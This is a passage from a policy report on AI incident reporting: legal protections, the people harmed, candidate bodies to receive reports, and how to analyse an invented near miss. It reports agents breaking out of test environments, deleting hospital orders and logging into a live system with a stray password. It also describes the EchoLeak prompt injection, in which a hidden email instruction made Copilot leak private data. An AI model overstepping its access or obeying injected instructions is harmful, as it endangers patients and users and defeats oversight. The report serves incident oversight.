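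| Hugging Face reports the break-in | Yes, as a cyberattack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI reports that its agents took over its software store and broke out | Possibly, since this was also a security failure in OpenAI's own network |
| Anthropic reports the visa applications | Probably not, since nobody's security failed |

In October the same task force described disclosure by AI companies as an obligation, but the December memo rewards voluntary reports. An agency could reasonably refuse a developer relief because it had to report anyway.

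The memo also offers more legal protection than a president can grant alone. In Stan's description, a company that comes forward could be protected from legal exposure for the incident itself, which goes beyond the 2015 Act. But the people most likely to sue over an incident are private citizens and state attorneys general, and a memo to federal agencies doesn't bind either. A LexBlog commentary on an earlier cybersecurity order similarly argued that the executive branch had no authority to indemnify companies or to exempt what they shared from freedom-of-information requests. The News International describes the memo as a temporary fix in case the 2015 Act lapses. The memo could replace some of the Act's restraint on regulators, but not its protection in court.

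On 3 December, the Justice Department issued a guide to how it will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use advanced AI. Officials presenting it emphasised real-time monitoring, independent testing and limits on the authority given to AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). They did not single out incident reporting. A company that fears prosecution has more to gain from the Criminal Division's older general policy, under which prosecutors may drop a case if the company discloses its own misconduct, cooperates and repairs the damage. Most AI incidents so far have not involved an obvious crime by the company, so this policy may matter little.

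### The engineer's position

None of these measures would stop a company from dismissing an engineer who reported without permission. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate, and from using contracts to prevent those reports. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

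The protection has three limits, and all three might have affected an OpenAI engineer who wanted to report the agents' messages in May 2026. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must also reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, the same high threshold that kept the Hugging Face incident out of the reporting rules. Finally, the employee must send the report to a recipient on the list. A federal host body would qualify but a university or charity would not, so an engineer who wrote to the AI Incident Database could lose protection they might have had by sending the same letter to the attorney general.

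Other laws fill some of the gaps. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU extends its whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the AI Act. A US Senate bill introduced in 2025 proposed protecting people who report security lapses at AI companies or serious dangers from AI, even if the company had broken no law. That matters for control incidents, which may not be illegal.

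A host body can't extend these laws, but it can publish a plain guide to them and ask developers to state in writing that their confidentiality agreements don't prevent staff from reporting to the host body. If a developer refused, its employees would at least know that it might enforce those agreements against them for reporting.

### The patient's lawsuit

These protections may shield negligence, deprive victims of evidence, and hide what the industry knows from the public. The usual answer is to protect the report but not the underlying facts. A plaintiff can't base a lawsuit on the company's report, but can still obtain the original records and question the witnesses.

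American law already contains versions of this rule. Plaintiffs can't use the US transport safety board's official accident reports in a damages suit, although they can use its investigators' factual findings. Under a 2005 law on patient safety, analysis that hospitals send to approved safety organisations is privileged, but the patient's original medical record is not.

Suppose the patient in the pharmacy case, whose antibiotic came a day late, develops complications and sues the agent's seller. The seller has sent a candid report to a host body, and a statute protects the report but not the facts it describes. The details below are invented.

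| What the report contains | Can the patient get it another way? |
|---|---|
| The log of the agent deleting forty orders | Yes, if the seller still has the original |
| A complaint from another customer about the readable password, sent that spring | Yes, by asking for earlier complaints |
| The technician's account of stopping the agent a week before | Yes, by questioning the technician, if the patient's lawyer knows about that night |
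| The engineers' opinion that they should have locked the password away | No, though an independent expert might reach the same view |
| A test made for the report, in which the agent used the password in 30 of 1,000 runs | Only by repeating the test on the same version of the agent |

In theory, the patient is in a strong position because she can obtain the spring complaint, which is probably the most damaging evidence. The engineers' protected opinion would also have helped her at trial, but they might never have written it down without the protection.

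However, the rule works badly when the people harmed don't know software was involved. The patient knows only that the antibiotic was late and may never learn that software deleted the order, so a right to the facts is of little use to her. The host body knows what happened but can't tell her. Protection for the report therefore needs a separate duty to tell the people harmed, and a company should not be able to meet that duty by filing a confidential report. Such a report on 12 August would not have helped the Australian agency that first heard about its Medicare portal in September.

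If the seller deletes the logs after 90 days, the extract in the report becomes the only copy, so protecting the report also protects the facts in it. A statute could deal with this by requiring any company that wants protection to keep the original logs, or by removing protection from an extract when the original no longer exists.

The test results are the hardest item, and they matter more in AI than in medicine or aviation. A hospital's record of an operation exists whether or not anyone analyses it, but the engineers learned how often the agent would use the password only by running it a thousand times for the report. If the result counts as a fact, the seller has a reason not to run the test. If it counts as part of the report, the patient loses the best evidence of how dangerous the product was, and she may be unable to reproduce it because the seller has withdrawn that version. A reasonable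 compromise would be to give plaintiffs access to the version involved in the incident, so that their own experts could repeat the test and the engineers' results could stay private.

Companies may also try to make damaging documents privileged by sending them to the safety body. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), a Florida hospital argued that the 2005 law allowed it to withhold records of adverse incidents from an injured patient's family. The state's Supreme Court ordered the hospital to release the records because Florida law required it to keep them anyway. Under an equivalent rule for AI, sending a copy to a voluntary scheme would not protect anything that another law requires a company to report or record.

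### Negligence and public knowledge

The rule does less to address the worry about negligence, because a seller that ignored the spring complaint would keep the same protection for its report as a careful one. Aviation's penalty waiver excludes crimes, accidents and deliberate violations, and an AI scheme could exclude companies that knew of a fault and did nothing. But a company can't always predict how officials will judge its conduct, and every exclusion gives its lawyers another reason to advise against filing. A host body with no penalties to waive would probably do better to keep all reports confidential and leave negligence to the courts, which can still obtain the facts.

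A lawsuit cannot make up for what the public loses when reports are confidential. GovAI points out that people did not learn about the recent AI incidents through the existing reporting regimes. If developers had been able to count a confidential report as disclosure, the public might have learned less in 2026. For example, if four developers had each confidentially reported the fault in Irregular's tests, it would have stayed secret unless the host body could publish its findings.

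SB 53 partly deals with this by having California officials publish anonymised yearly summaries of the incident reports, starting in 2027. A year is a long time to wait, and a summary of a few reports may have to be vague to hide who filed them. A host body could instead promise each company confidentiality for a fixed period, long enough to repair the fault, and then publish an account of what failed without naming the company. Some readers would guess the name, and that risk would deter some companies from filing, but the public would learn what failed at the others in return for protecting them.

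## Choosing the body that receives the reports

The protection a company or an engineer gets depends on which body receives the report, and the United States had not settled on one by the end of 2026. Hoefer notes that the October guidance created channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA. Emil Michael, meanwhile, was designing a separate process for the White House task force. The states also want reports, so a developer with one serious incident could have half a dozen places to report it.

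### What a recipient needs

The body that receives reports should be independent of whoever can punish the people reporting to it. Pilots who distrusted the FAA were willing to report to NASA, which could not fine or ground them.

The body that receives the reports also needs the technical skill to read an agent's logs and distinguish a model that misunderstood its task from one that was hiding what it did. Few people have this skill, and AI developers employ many of them.

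The host's legal power to keep reports secret matters because a promise of confidentiality offers little protection if a court can order the host to hand over its files.

Protecting dangerous details from thieves and spies is a separate problem. A report might describe an unrepaired security flaw in a hospital's ordering system, or the steps by which a chatbot helped someone work on a pathogen. The host needs vetted staff and secure storage. It also needs someone to watch the inbox. OpenAI's warning to Services Australia, for example, went unread for almost 36 hours.

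The last requirement is stable funding. A host that closes after two years leaves behind confidential reports that perhaps nobody has a duty to protect.

No existing body meets all five criteria. The ratings below are rough judgements of how well each body would handle candid, voluntary reports about AI. A new statute or written agreement could change several of them.

| Body | Independence from punishers | Technical skill | Legal secrecy | Dangerous details | Stable funding |
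|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI centre | Fair | Strong | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| CISA | Fair | Strong on cyberattacks only | Strong on cyberattacks only | Strong | Fair |
| A research agency in NASA's role | Strong | Strong, if it already tests AI | Fair | Strong, if it holds classified work | Fair |
| A statistical agency | Strong | Weak at first | Strong | Fair | Fair |
| California's and New York's offices | Fair in California, weak in New York | Weak but growing | Fair | Fair | Fair |
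| EU AI Office | Weak | Fair | Fair | Fair | Strong |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strong | Strong | Fair | Strong | Fair |
| Frontier Model Forum or an information-sharing centre | Strong | Strong | Weak outside cybersecurity | Fair | Fair |
| A self-regulatory organisation | Weak | Strong | Weak | Fair | Strong |
| AI Incident Database | Strong | Fair | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| MITRE | Strong | Strong on cyberattacks | Fair | Strong | Fair |

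### The case for NIST

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre is part of NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name it used when it co-wrote the October guidance. It tests models and develops standards, and it has no power to fine anyone. It is still some way from running a full reporting system. After a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST listed sharing incident information as future work, along with the question of how to divide duties among developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users.

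The best-known US proposal would have NIST receive the reports. *Message Incoming* (2024), by Croxton, Robusto and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), asked Congress to create a voluntary national AI Incident Reporting Hub there. They argued that NIST works closely with companies without regulating them, so it could fill the role NASA has in aviation incident reporting. NIST also had experience from the National Vulnerability Database, in which its experts analyse reported software flaws. They considered CISA but saw no reason to think its staff could judge harms such as algorithmic discrimination or AI's help with chemical and biological weapons.

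The hub's form would require little detail but let companies add as much as they wanted. Reporters could reveal their names only to the hub's staff. In return for reporting, contributors might see the hub's data earlier or in fuller form than others. A company that refused to let the hub share even a redacted version of its report would lose this access. Few proposals offer companies anything beyond goodwill for reporting. The offer of access raises *B*, the gain from reporting in the earlier model, and discourages companies from reading others' reports while filing none.

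David Robusto, one of the four authors, made a similar case in a memo for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, so the two proposals shouldn't count as independent endorsements. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, his memo, places more emphasis on having a law, which would make the hub harder to abolish and let it guarantee confidentiality. Existing AI databases that lack this guarantee mostly collect cases the press has already covered. Robusto also cites NIST's AI safety consortium, which has nearly 300 members, as evidence that companies will work with it. Both documents call for protecting employees who report.

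In 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure AI Act, which would have created a public database of AI safety and security incidents, and a House committee approved a bill that called for a study of how to set one up. Neither became law.

NIST's record is less reassuring than these proposals imply. In early 2024, shortly before the FAS proposal appeared, NIST fell behind on its National Vulnerability Database, leaving thousands of new software flaws unanalyzed. A reporting hub could develop a similar backlog if Congress gave it a fixed budget and the number of reports doubled.

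The plan itself also has a weakness, because Croxton and colleagues would let the hub's staff share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, both of which can take companies to court. They do say the hub should take steps to minimise retribution. NASA, by contrast, passes on only reports of crimes and accidents. A developer's lawyers would probably see little difference between reporting to the hub and to the Justice Department, unless a statute limited what prosecutors could do with the reports.

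Another difficulty is that NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, the tool that Michael threatened to use against developers that do not cooperate. NIST's staff might sincerely promise that a report will not be used against its author, but the promise would mean little without the commerce secretary's signature.

Croxton and colleagues estimate that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. They took the lower figure from the AI Safety Institute's initial funding. The upper figure is well below the $73.9 million that CISA's mandatory cyber reporting programme received in 2024. They treat that amount as a ceiling because the programme also has to write regulations. NASA spends far less on its aviation reports, but it has had fifty years to refine the process and doesn't have to compete with AI developers for staff.

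### CISA and the Pentagon

CISA helps companies and public bodies defend themselves against cyberattacks. It also pays for the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), which gives each publicly known software flaw a standard number. A 2022 law on critical infrastructure directs CISA to collect mandatory reports of serious cyber incidents, lets it subpoena companies that fail to report, and restricts the use of those reports in court and by regulators. Reports of stolen model weights would therefore have better legal protection at CISA than at most other candidates, if the developer and the incident fell within the law, but the law would be little help with an incident such as a false tip to the police.

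CISA's political position is also weak. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency, which co-wrote the October guidance, was "nowhere to be seen" in the AI task force the president announced earlier that month. CISA would make more sense as the second recipient of reports about hacking than as the main recipient of AI incident reports.

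Michael's process has the opposite strengths. The Pentagon can store classified material and has more money than any other candidate. But developers would be reporting to Michael, who has threatened to cut off their foreign customers, and Congress has given their reports no special protection. They would therefore probably report only what they expected him to find out soon anyway.

The administration also runs a channel that is easy to confuse with incident reporting. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services, such as banks and hospitals, exchange information about software weaknesses that advanced AI has found. The Treasury, the Pentagon, the NSA and the National Cyber Director's office set it up under an executive order of June 2026. An AI agent that deletes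 a hospital's orders would fall outside the group's purpose, because the group deals with flaws that AI finds in other software. But the same security staff at a developer might well handle both kinds of report, and the group gives them contacts.

### A research centre in NASA's role

An AI counterpart to NASA's role in aviation incident reporting would be a body that already studies how models fail, can keep secrets safe and has no power to punish. The closest candidates are national laboratories and federally funded research centres, which work for the government but are not regulators.

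Sandia National Laboratories and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute are two possible recipients. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, suggests that either could connect the national security agencies with industry and help decide which dangers to measure. Nguyen was writing about testing, but reporting would need much the same staff and facilities. The Software Engineering Institute also has useful experience, because its CERT Coordination Center has taken reports of software flaws since 1988 and worked with vendors to fix them before the flaws are made public.

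Such a centre would still need funding from an agency and written promises from the enforcers. Its independence would also depend on the funding contract. If the Pentagon funded the centre and could read every report, developers would treat it as part of the Pentagon.

A statistical agency could offer stronger secrecy under the law that protects offshore drilling reports, but it would need the company's consent to issue a warning that identified a product. It could collect the periodic counts of minor near misses well, which nobody needs within hours.

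### Regulators that already receive reports

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the attorney general enforces the law. This resembles the split between NASA and the FAA, but without the waiver, and the two offices serve the same state. The emergency office spends most of its time on events like wildfires and earthquakes, but it is acquiring some AI expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report with Ziosi, has since moved there from Oxford University, according to the report.

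New York put its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department already requires those companies to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, so its officials know how to handle reports on a short deadline. But the new office also writes the rules for the companies that report to it. In Illinois, the attorney general receives the reports directly.

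The European Union's AI Office combines the roles more completely. It supervises and can investigate developers of the most capable models, and it receives their incident reports. It is part of the European Commission, which can fine those developers. The AI Act requires officials to protect confidential business information, and the EU budget gives the office steadier funding than most candidates have. The disadvantage is that a developer unsure whether it has to report an incident might conclude that keeping quiet is safer. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in without clearly having to, and then came under investigation.

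These offices are reasonable recipients for legally required reports. A host for voluntary reports could operate alongside them, with its own staff and files, and tell companies that filing with it does not satisfy a legal duty to report.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Among existing bodies, the UK's institute comes closest to NASA's position. It is a government research organisation that tests frontier models, often with the developers' cooperation, and it cannot fine a company or order it to withdraw a product. Its staff are used to reading records of what agents do. British freedom-of-information law applies to it, but has exemptions for information supplied in confidence.

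A British institute's promises would carry less weight abroad. Most frontier developers are American, and the institute cannot stop a US prosecutor or plaintiff from demanding an American company's own copy of a report.

The institute can also cause incidents, as it did in its July test of Mythos 5, so it would sometimes have to investigate itself. An outside reviewer for those cases would solve most of the problem, and NIST's centre would need one for the same reason.

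### SAFE, the industry's exchange

The most developed industry plan is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. On 4 August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and other organisations, published it as a draft for comment. The alliance names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that the coalition had more than 120 organisations.

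Members would have to report an incident if an AI system

- gets into another organisation's system, or exploits it, without permission
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation.

Members would also report certain near misses and preserve the evidence, including prompts, records of what the agent did, and the permissions and credentials it held. The draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that believing an environment was simulated does not excuse a member from reporting. Google's explanation for Gemini's break-ins would therefore not have changed a member's duty to report.

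SAFE's deadlines are stricter than those in most laws. The right-hand column below applies them to OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, counting from 12 August, when OpenAI had the breach on record.

| Step | SAFE's deadline | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the organisations affected | As soon as possible | OpenAI did so on 10 September |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | 4 business days | 18 August |
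| Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days | 11 September |
| Report on repairs | 90 days | 10 November |

Cybersecurity Dive also reports that members would have 72 hours to notify customers of a credible exposure of their data, and that the 30-day publication deadline is subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. Those constraints could justify a long delay in publication, although members would still have to file the confidential report.

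The deadlines would not have bound OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither belonged to the alliance when the draft came out. That is a serious gap, since their models were responsible for most of the break-ins that became public in 2026. An exchange made up largely of security firms, software companies and potential victims could still be useful, because those organisations sometimes notice an intrusion before the developer does. Hugging Face, which helped write the draft, was one of the victims and noticed its intrusion before the developer did.

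Members get no formal safe harbour. The alliance is relying on them to share anyway, as security teams already share information about attackers. Julien Soriano, an Nvidia security executive, told Axios there had been very little pushback. The comparison with security teams may be too generous, because an AI developer reporting to SAFE may be describing its own mistake rather than someone else's crime.

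The alliance says it modelled SAFE on NASA's aviation scheme. Justin Boitano, another Nvidia executive, compared the software that surrounds an agent and records its actions to a flight recorder. In aviation, flight recorders are used mainly in accident investigations, while NASA's scheme relies on pilots' written reports. SAFE would combine recordings with written reports, which could explain incidents better than either alone. But the files would be much more sensitive, and companies would be slower to hand over logs and credentials than pilots are to describe what happened.

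Despite its name, SAFE would cover only incidents in which someone's security has failed. That includes the pharmacy agent that enters the live ordering system, but not a chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice.

Another concern is Nvidia's influence over the alliance, which it started. *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) raised the problem of an industry consortium that takes its direction largely from one company. Nvidia also sells chips to many of the companies whose failures the exchange would examine. In September 2026, the alliance joined the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that runs many shared software projects. The draft calls for independent governance, with no vendor or part of the industry controlling the findings. That is the right aim, but the alliance will have to show who sits on the governing body and who pays for it.

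Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". This protects SAFE from political direction, but members will want to know what the observers can see, because an official from an enforcement agency who hears about a breach might later act on it.

### The Forum, an information centre and a regulator run by its members

Frontier developers already have a shared organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, but it prefers to keep information sharing separate from incident reporting. It defines sharing as a continuing exchange that everybody contributes to and benefits from before anything has gone wrong, whereas a report is triggered by a defined event. The Forum warns that mixing the two could damage the trust that sharing depends on. That is a good reason to give a reporting scheme its own staff and files, though the argument also suits companies that would rather not report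 to anyone. The Forum could pass warnings between its members quickly, but it would be a poor judge of a dispute between a member and a hospital because its members fund it.

An information sharing and analysis centre is a similar arrangement with wider membership. Banks and power companies have used such centres for years to warn one another about cyberattacks, and the US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for one devoted to AI. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended including the AI industry as well as the businesses that need protection (CNAS, 2025). The centre would need the developers to explain what caused the damage that other members report.

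The proposal with the most political support in 2026 came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. On 14 July, he called for a standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by brokers and polices them under a government agency's supervision. Developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

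Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept the model but list what could go wrong with it:

- Companies would be paying their own examiners, as the issuers of bonds paid the credit-rating agencies that failed before the 2008 financial crisis.
- A body with access to every laboratory's unreleased models would become a leading target for spies.
- Allied governments might not accept an American industry body as the judge of international standards.
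- Developers could still decide what the body sees, unless its access were guaranteed.

They would keep AI companies' money away from the people who define "safe", and write funding and access into the same multi-year agreements so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. They also want three levels of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, confidential findings for the laboratory, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. The body that receives incident reports could sort them into similar levels.

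By October the idea had moved closer to government policy. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) had signed an accord with the president that encouraged them to meet regularly and set safety standards. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen expected the task force to let the companies form a self-regulatory organisation. The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, once led the agency that supervises FINRA. The five traps Nguyen identified concern who sets the safety standards, whether the public and allies see the body as legitimate, how it responds to national security incidents, how to secure open models, and how to compete with China.

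Nguyen's remedies for the first two include expanding membership beyond the six founders to government laboratories, public-interest groups, and banks and health companies that use frontier AI, and giving allies such as the UK's institute a forum. Nguyen also recommends that the task force and the industry body jointly write procedures for notifying the government of major incidents. This is sensible for emergencies but would help less with near misses, because engineers are unlikely to volunteer an embarrassing one to a body made up of their employer, its rivals and the government.

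FINRA can also fine brokers and bar them from the industry. An AI body with similar powers could punish the companies that report incidents, and their competitors would partly run it. If Congress or the White House creates such a body, it would be safest to keep incident reports in a separate organisation, whose staff could share findings with the body but not the files themselves.

### Databases and MITRE

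The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, which needs nobody's permission to operate. Croxton and colleagues think it serves public accountability better than government analysis, but note that it lasts only as long as its organisation supports it. Sending it an account of an unrepaired flaw would be risky, because its purpose is to publish reports.

MITRE is a much larger non-profit that operates research centres for the US government, one of which maintains the CVE list with funding from CISA. Since 2024, MITRE has also collected reports of attacks on AI systems and shared them with contributors after removing identifying details. It has the technical staff and experience with confidentiality that a host needs, but its funding is the weak point. In April 2025, MITRE warned that its government contract for the CVE list would expire the next day. CISA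 extended the contract at the last moment, after security teams around the world had begun to plan for losing the list.

MITRE or the Software Engineering Institute would probably be the best host for a voluntary American reporting system that had to open in 2027. Either could start under a contract, without a new agency. The contract should run for several years, list the agencies that have promised not to use the reports for enforcement, and specify who takes over the files if funding ends. NIST could then use the findings to write standards, which is closer to what it does well.

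### One country, many sectors or the whole world

The argument for a single national host is that AI failures cross industries. Croxton and colleagues say the relevant information is scattered across the country and many sectors, so the federal government should collect it. If agents built on the same model failed at a pharmacy and a bank, neither the medicines regulator nor the banking regulator would see both failures.

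Sector hosts have the expertise to judge how serious an incident is. A pharmacist can tell which of forty missing orders might have killed someone, and an AI specialist usually can't. Hospitals, airlines and carmakers also have reporting systems already, and a second system would add work for busy staff. But relying on the existing systems alone may leave companies with another set of incompatible forms, like the one Healey found in cybersecurity. Sector and national hosts can work together if a hospital reports once to its usual body, which then forwards anything involving AI to the national host, much as airlines forward their employees' reports to NASA.

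The argument for an international host is that an AI company can release the same model everywhere at once. Gabriel Accascina, the pilot and former UN official, argues in CircleID that SAFE leaves out international public institutions entirely. Accascina compares this with the internet's naming system, which the United States handed to a private body in 1998. That body worked, but it took until 2016 to settle its international standing, after other countries had spent years objecting to arrangements they had no part in making. Accascina wants international bodies to help define the categories, design the data formats and share the lessons with countries that have no AI companies of their own, but not to have a veto or read confidential reports.

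The OECD is the obvious candidate for some of this work. It runs the news-based monitor and has published work towards a common reporting framework, a shared set of questions that countries could put on their forms. It cannot make anyone answer them. Many of the countries where people will use AI, including China, are also not members, which is why Accascina would bring in the United Nations and its telecommunications agency, the ITU.

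Secrecy is the main obstacle to going further. Governments will not send a foreign body the details of a model that can help make a weapon. American developers would worry that their reports would lose the protection of American law, and US export controls already restrict what nuclear operators can tell their foreign counterparts. CNAS nevertheless recommends working with international partners, including adversaries, on how to respond to AI incidents as they happen. That seems realistic for sharing emergency contacts and agreeing on the wording of a warning, but not for sharing full reports.

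On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

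### One fault in three countries

Suppose a developer in California updates its model on a Monday, and the new version is more likely to use any password it finds. The pharmacy agent runs on that model in hospitals in San Diego, Lyon and Toronto. On Tuesday it deletes forty orders in San Diego, but the staff notice before anyone is hurt. The company that sells the agent learns about the deletions that afternoon. On Wednesday the agent deletes twelve orders in Lyon, where a patient misses two doses of a heart drug and ends up in intensive care. On Thursday a technician in Toronto sees the agent opening the live system and stops it.

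| Arrangement | What happens to the San Diego report | How Toronto might get a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Health bodies in each country | A patient-safety organisation treats it as a fault in one hospital's ordering system | Only if the seller or another health body passes it on |
| A national AI host in each country | The US host links it to Monday's update and warns American users | Only if the US host has an agreement with Canada |
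| SAFE, with the seller as a member | The seller reports to SAFE by the following Monday | From the seller, as soon as possible |
| The Paris Call | The US government has promised nothing | From France, after the injury in Lyon, with no deadline |
| An international host | Its staff can match it with the case in Lyon | Directly from the host, if the hospitals or the seller reported |

The health bodies would understand the injury best. The French authorities would see at once why the missing heart drug mattered, but they might spend days examining the hospital's software before anyone asked which model the agent was running.

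National AI hosts would be better at finding the cause, and the American one might also warn banks that used the same model. They would be weaker at sharing reports across borders. The US host may have promised the seller that it would not share the report, and a cautious lawyer would read that promise as ruling out sharing it with Canada. Legal duties to report would help little. Nobody in San Diego was hurt, so California's law would probably not require a report. The injury in Lyon may well count as serious harm under the EU's AI Act, but the code of practice gives the developer up to fifteen days to report it, and the report goes to the AI Office in Brussels. The near miss in Toronto might not be recorded anywhere.

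SAFE would be quickest because a seller knows its customers wherever they are. If the seller had not joined, SAFE might receive no report. The Paris Call could also help if the model's developer had signed it, since the company's promise to share serious alerts doesn't depend on whether the US government signed. But the developer might not know what happened in San Diego until the seller told it.

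An international body would be best placed to see the pattern across incidents, but it would also have the most trouble getting reports, because the seller would have to trust a new institution in another jurisdiction within a day of discovering an embarrassing fault.

Toronto needed only a few details from the San Diego report: the agent's name and version, the fact that it was entering live systems and deleting orders, and instructions for switching it off. The reporting form could ask the seller to let the national host send those details abroad the same day, while the logs and the engineers' explanations stay in the country. The OECD could help countries agree on the wording. A report filed on Tuesday afternoon could then have reached Lyon before Wednesday's deletions, provided somebody there was reading the alerts.

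## Turning a report into a lesson others can use

Sidhu and colleagues point out that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk. Somebody has to work out what went wrong, tell the people who could make the same mistake, and check whether they acted on it. An invented near miss shows what this involves.

A frontier developer is testing a new model as a pharmacy agent on a software supplier's copy of a hospital's ordering system. At 02:14 on Tuesday 2 March 2027, the copy stops responding. The agent searches its working folder and finds the address and password of the hospital's live system in a settings file the supplier left there. It tries to log in twice, but both attempts fail because the hospital happened to change the password the previous Friday. At 09:30 an engineer reviewing the night's failed runs notices the attempts.

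Federal officials might already call this a control incident, since the agent left its test. The host body can settle the label later.

### The first day

The engineer sends a first notice that morning. The form covers what the agent did, which model and version it was running, whether the incident could happen again that night, and whether the affected organisation knows. The engineer can answer "unknown" to the question about causes. The host body replies the same day with a dated receipt and the name of an analyst. The developer also calls the hospital, which needs to know that its supplier leaves passwords in test copies.

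The most urgent request in the host body's reply is to keep the logs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, noted that Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing. If a full report is due after 60 days, the evidence may have been deleted a month earlier. Developers may keep their own test records for longer, but a hospital using the finished product might depend on the default storage period.

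The developer copies the logs to storage that neither the agent nor the test team can alter, and records everyone who handles the copy. The copy also has to be usable. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA wants federal agencies to plan their logging around whether they could use the logs during an attack. For an agent, that means storing at least the time and session number with each action.

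Finding the cause of an incident can take weeks, so the *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) recommends deciding before an AI system goes into use what to do with it during the investigation. In this case, the developer suspends every test that uses the supplier's copies and lets the others continue.

### Severity and novelty

Nobody was hurt, so a scale based on actual harm would rank this report lowest. The analyst should instead score what would probably have happened if the password had worked. An agent able to delete orders across a whole hospital would rank high on any sensible scale. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists seven factors to record, including how many people were exposed, how long the harm lasted and whether anyone could undo it. Dixon and Frase leave the rating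 scale to later work, as do NIST, NSA and CISA, so a host body would have to write its own.

Whether an incident is new depends on what the host body already has on file. CISA revised its cyber incident form in November 2026 partly to help analysts spot attacks that might be linked (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). An AI incident form can do the same if it asks for details that analysts can match, such as the model version, the supplier and the tool the agent used. Broad categories match incidents that went wrong in different ways. Ezell and colleagues mention two accidents that involved the same self-driving vehicle and similar harm, but one involved unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign.

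A severe event deserves an investigation and an alert, and if it is familiar, the analyst should also ask why the last alert didn't prevent it. For a minor event, the analyst makes a phone call if it is unfamiliar and adds it to a count if it is familiar. In this case, the analyst finds two older reports of agents using stray passwords, but none involving a supplier's test copy, and opens an investigation.

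### Why a written account is not enough

The engineer first reports that the agent lost its practice system and tried but failed to connect to a live one, and that the team has corrected the configuration. All of this is true, but it could describe many different events. The analyst follows up by asking for four kinds of evidence.

- **Prompts** show what people told the agent. If they told it to stay inside the copy, it broke a limit. If they told it to finish by any available means, the instruction was part of the problem.
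- **Tool calls** are the commands an agent sends to other programs, for instance to open a file. In order and with times, they show whether the agent searched for a password or came across one while trying to repair the copy.
- **The model version** lets analysts link reports and repeat the event. It also points to recent changes. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial separately.
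- **Permissions** show how bad the event could have been. If the account could only read orders, the danger was to privacy, but an account that could delete them put patients at risk.

A model's written reasoning also helps, because it may include an explicit plan. But Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always reflect the reasoning behind the action, so analysts should check it against the tool calls.

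They also describe EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. Microsoft repaired the flaw after researchers reported it. Outsiders had only the public notices, which did not establish whether Copilot had misidentified the hidden text as a user's request or had identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. They therefore could not judge whether the repair dealt with the right fault.

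A host body can tell it has this problem when most of its files list the cause as "misconfiguration" and its analysts can't work out the order of the agent's actions.

### Three lists of fields

The OECD's form is the obvious starting point for a host body that wants its reports to match those of other countries. The form, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the event, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The table compares it with the other two lists on the evidence others need to learn from a report.

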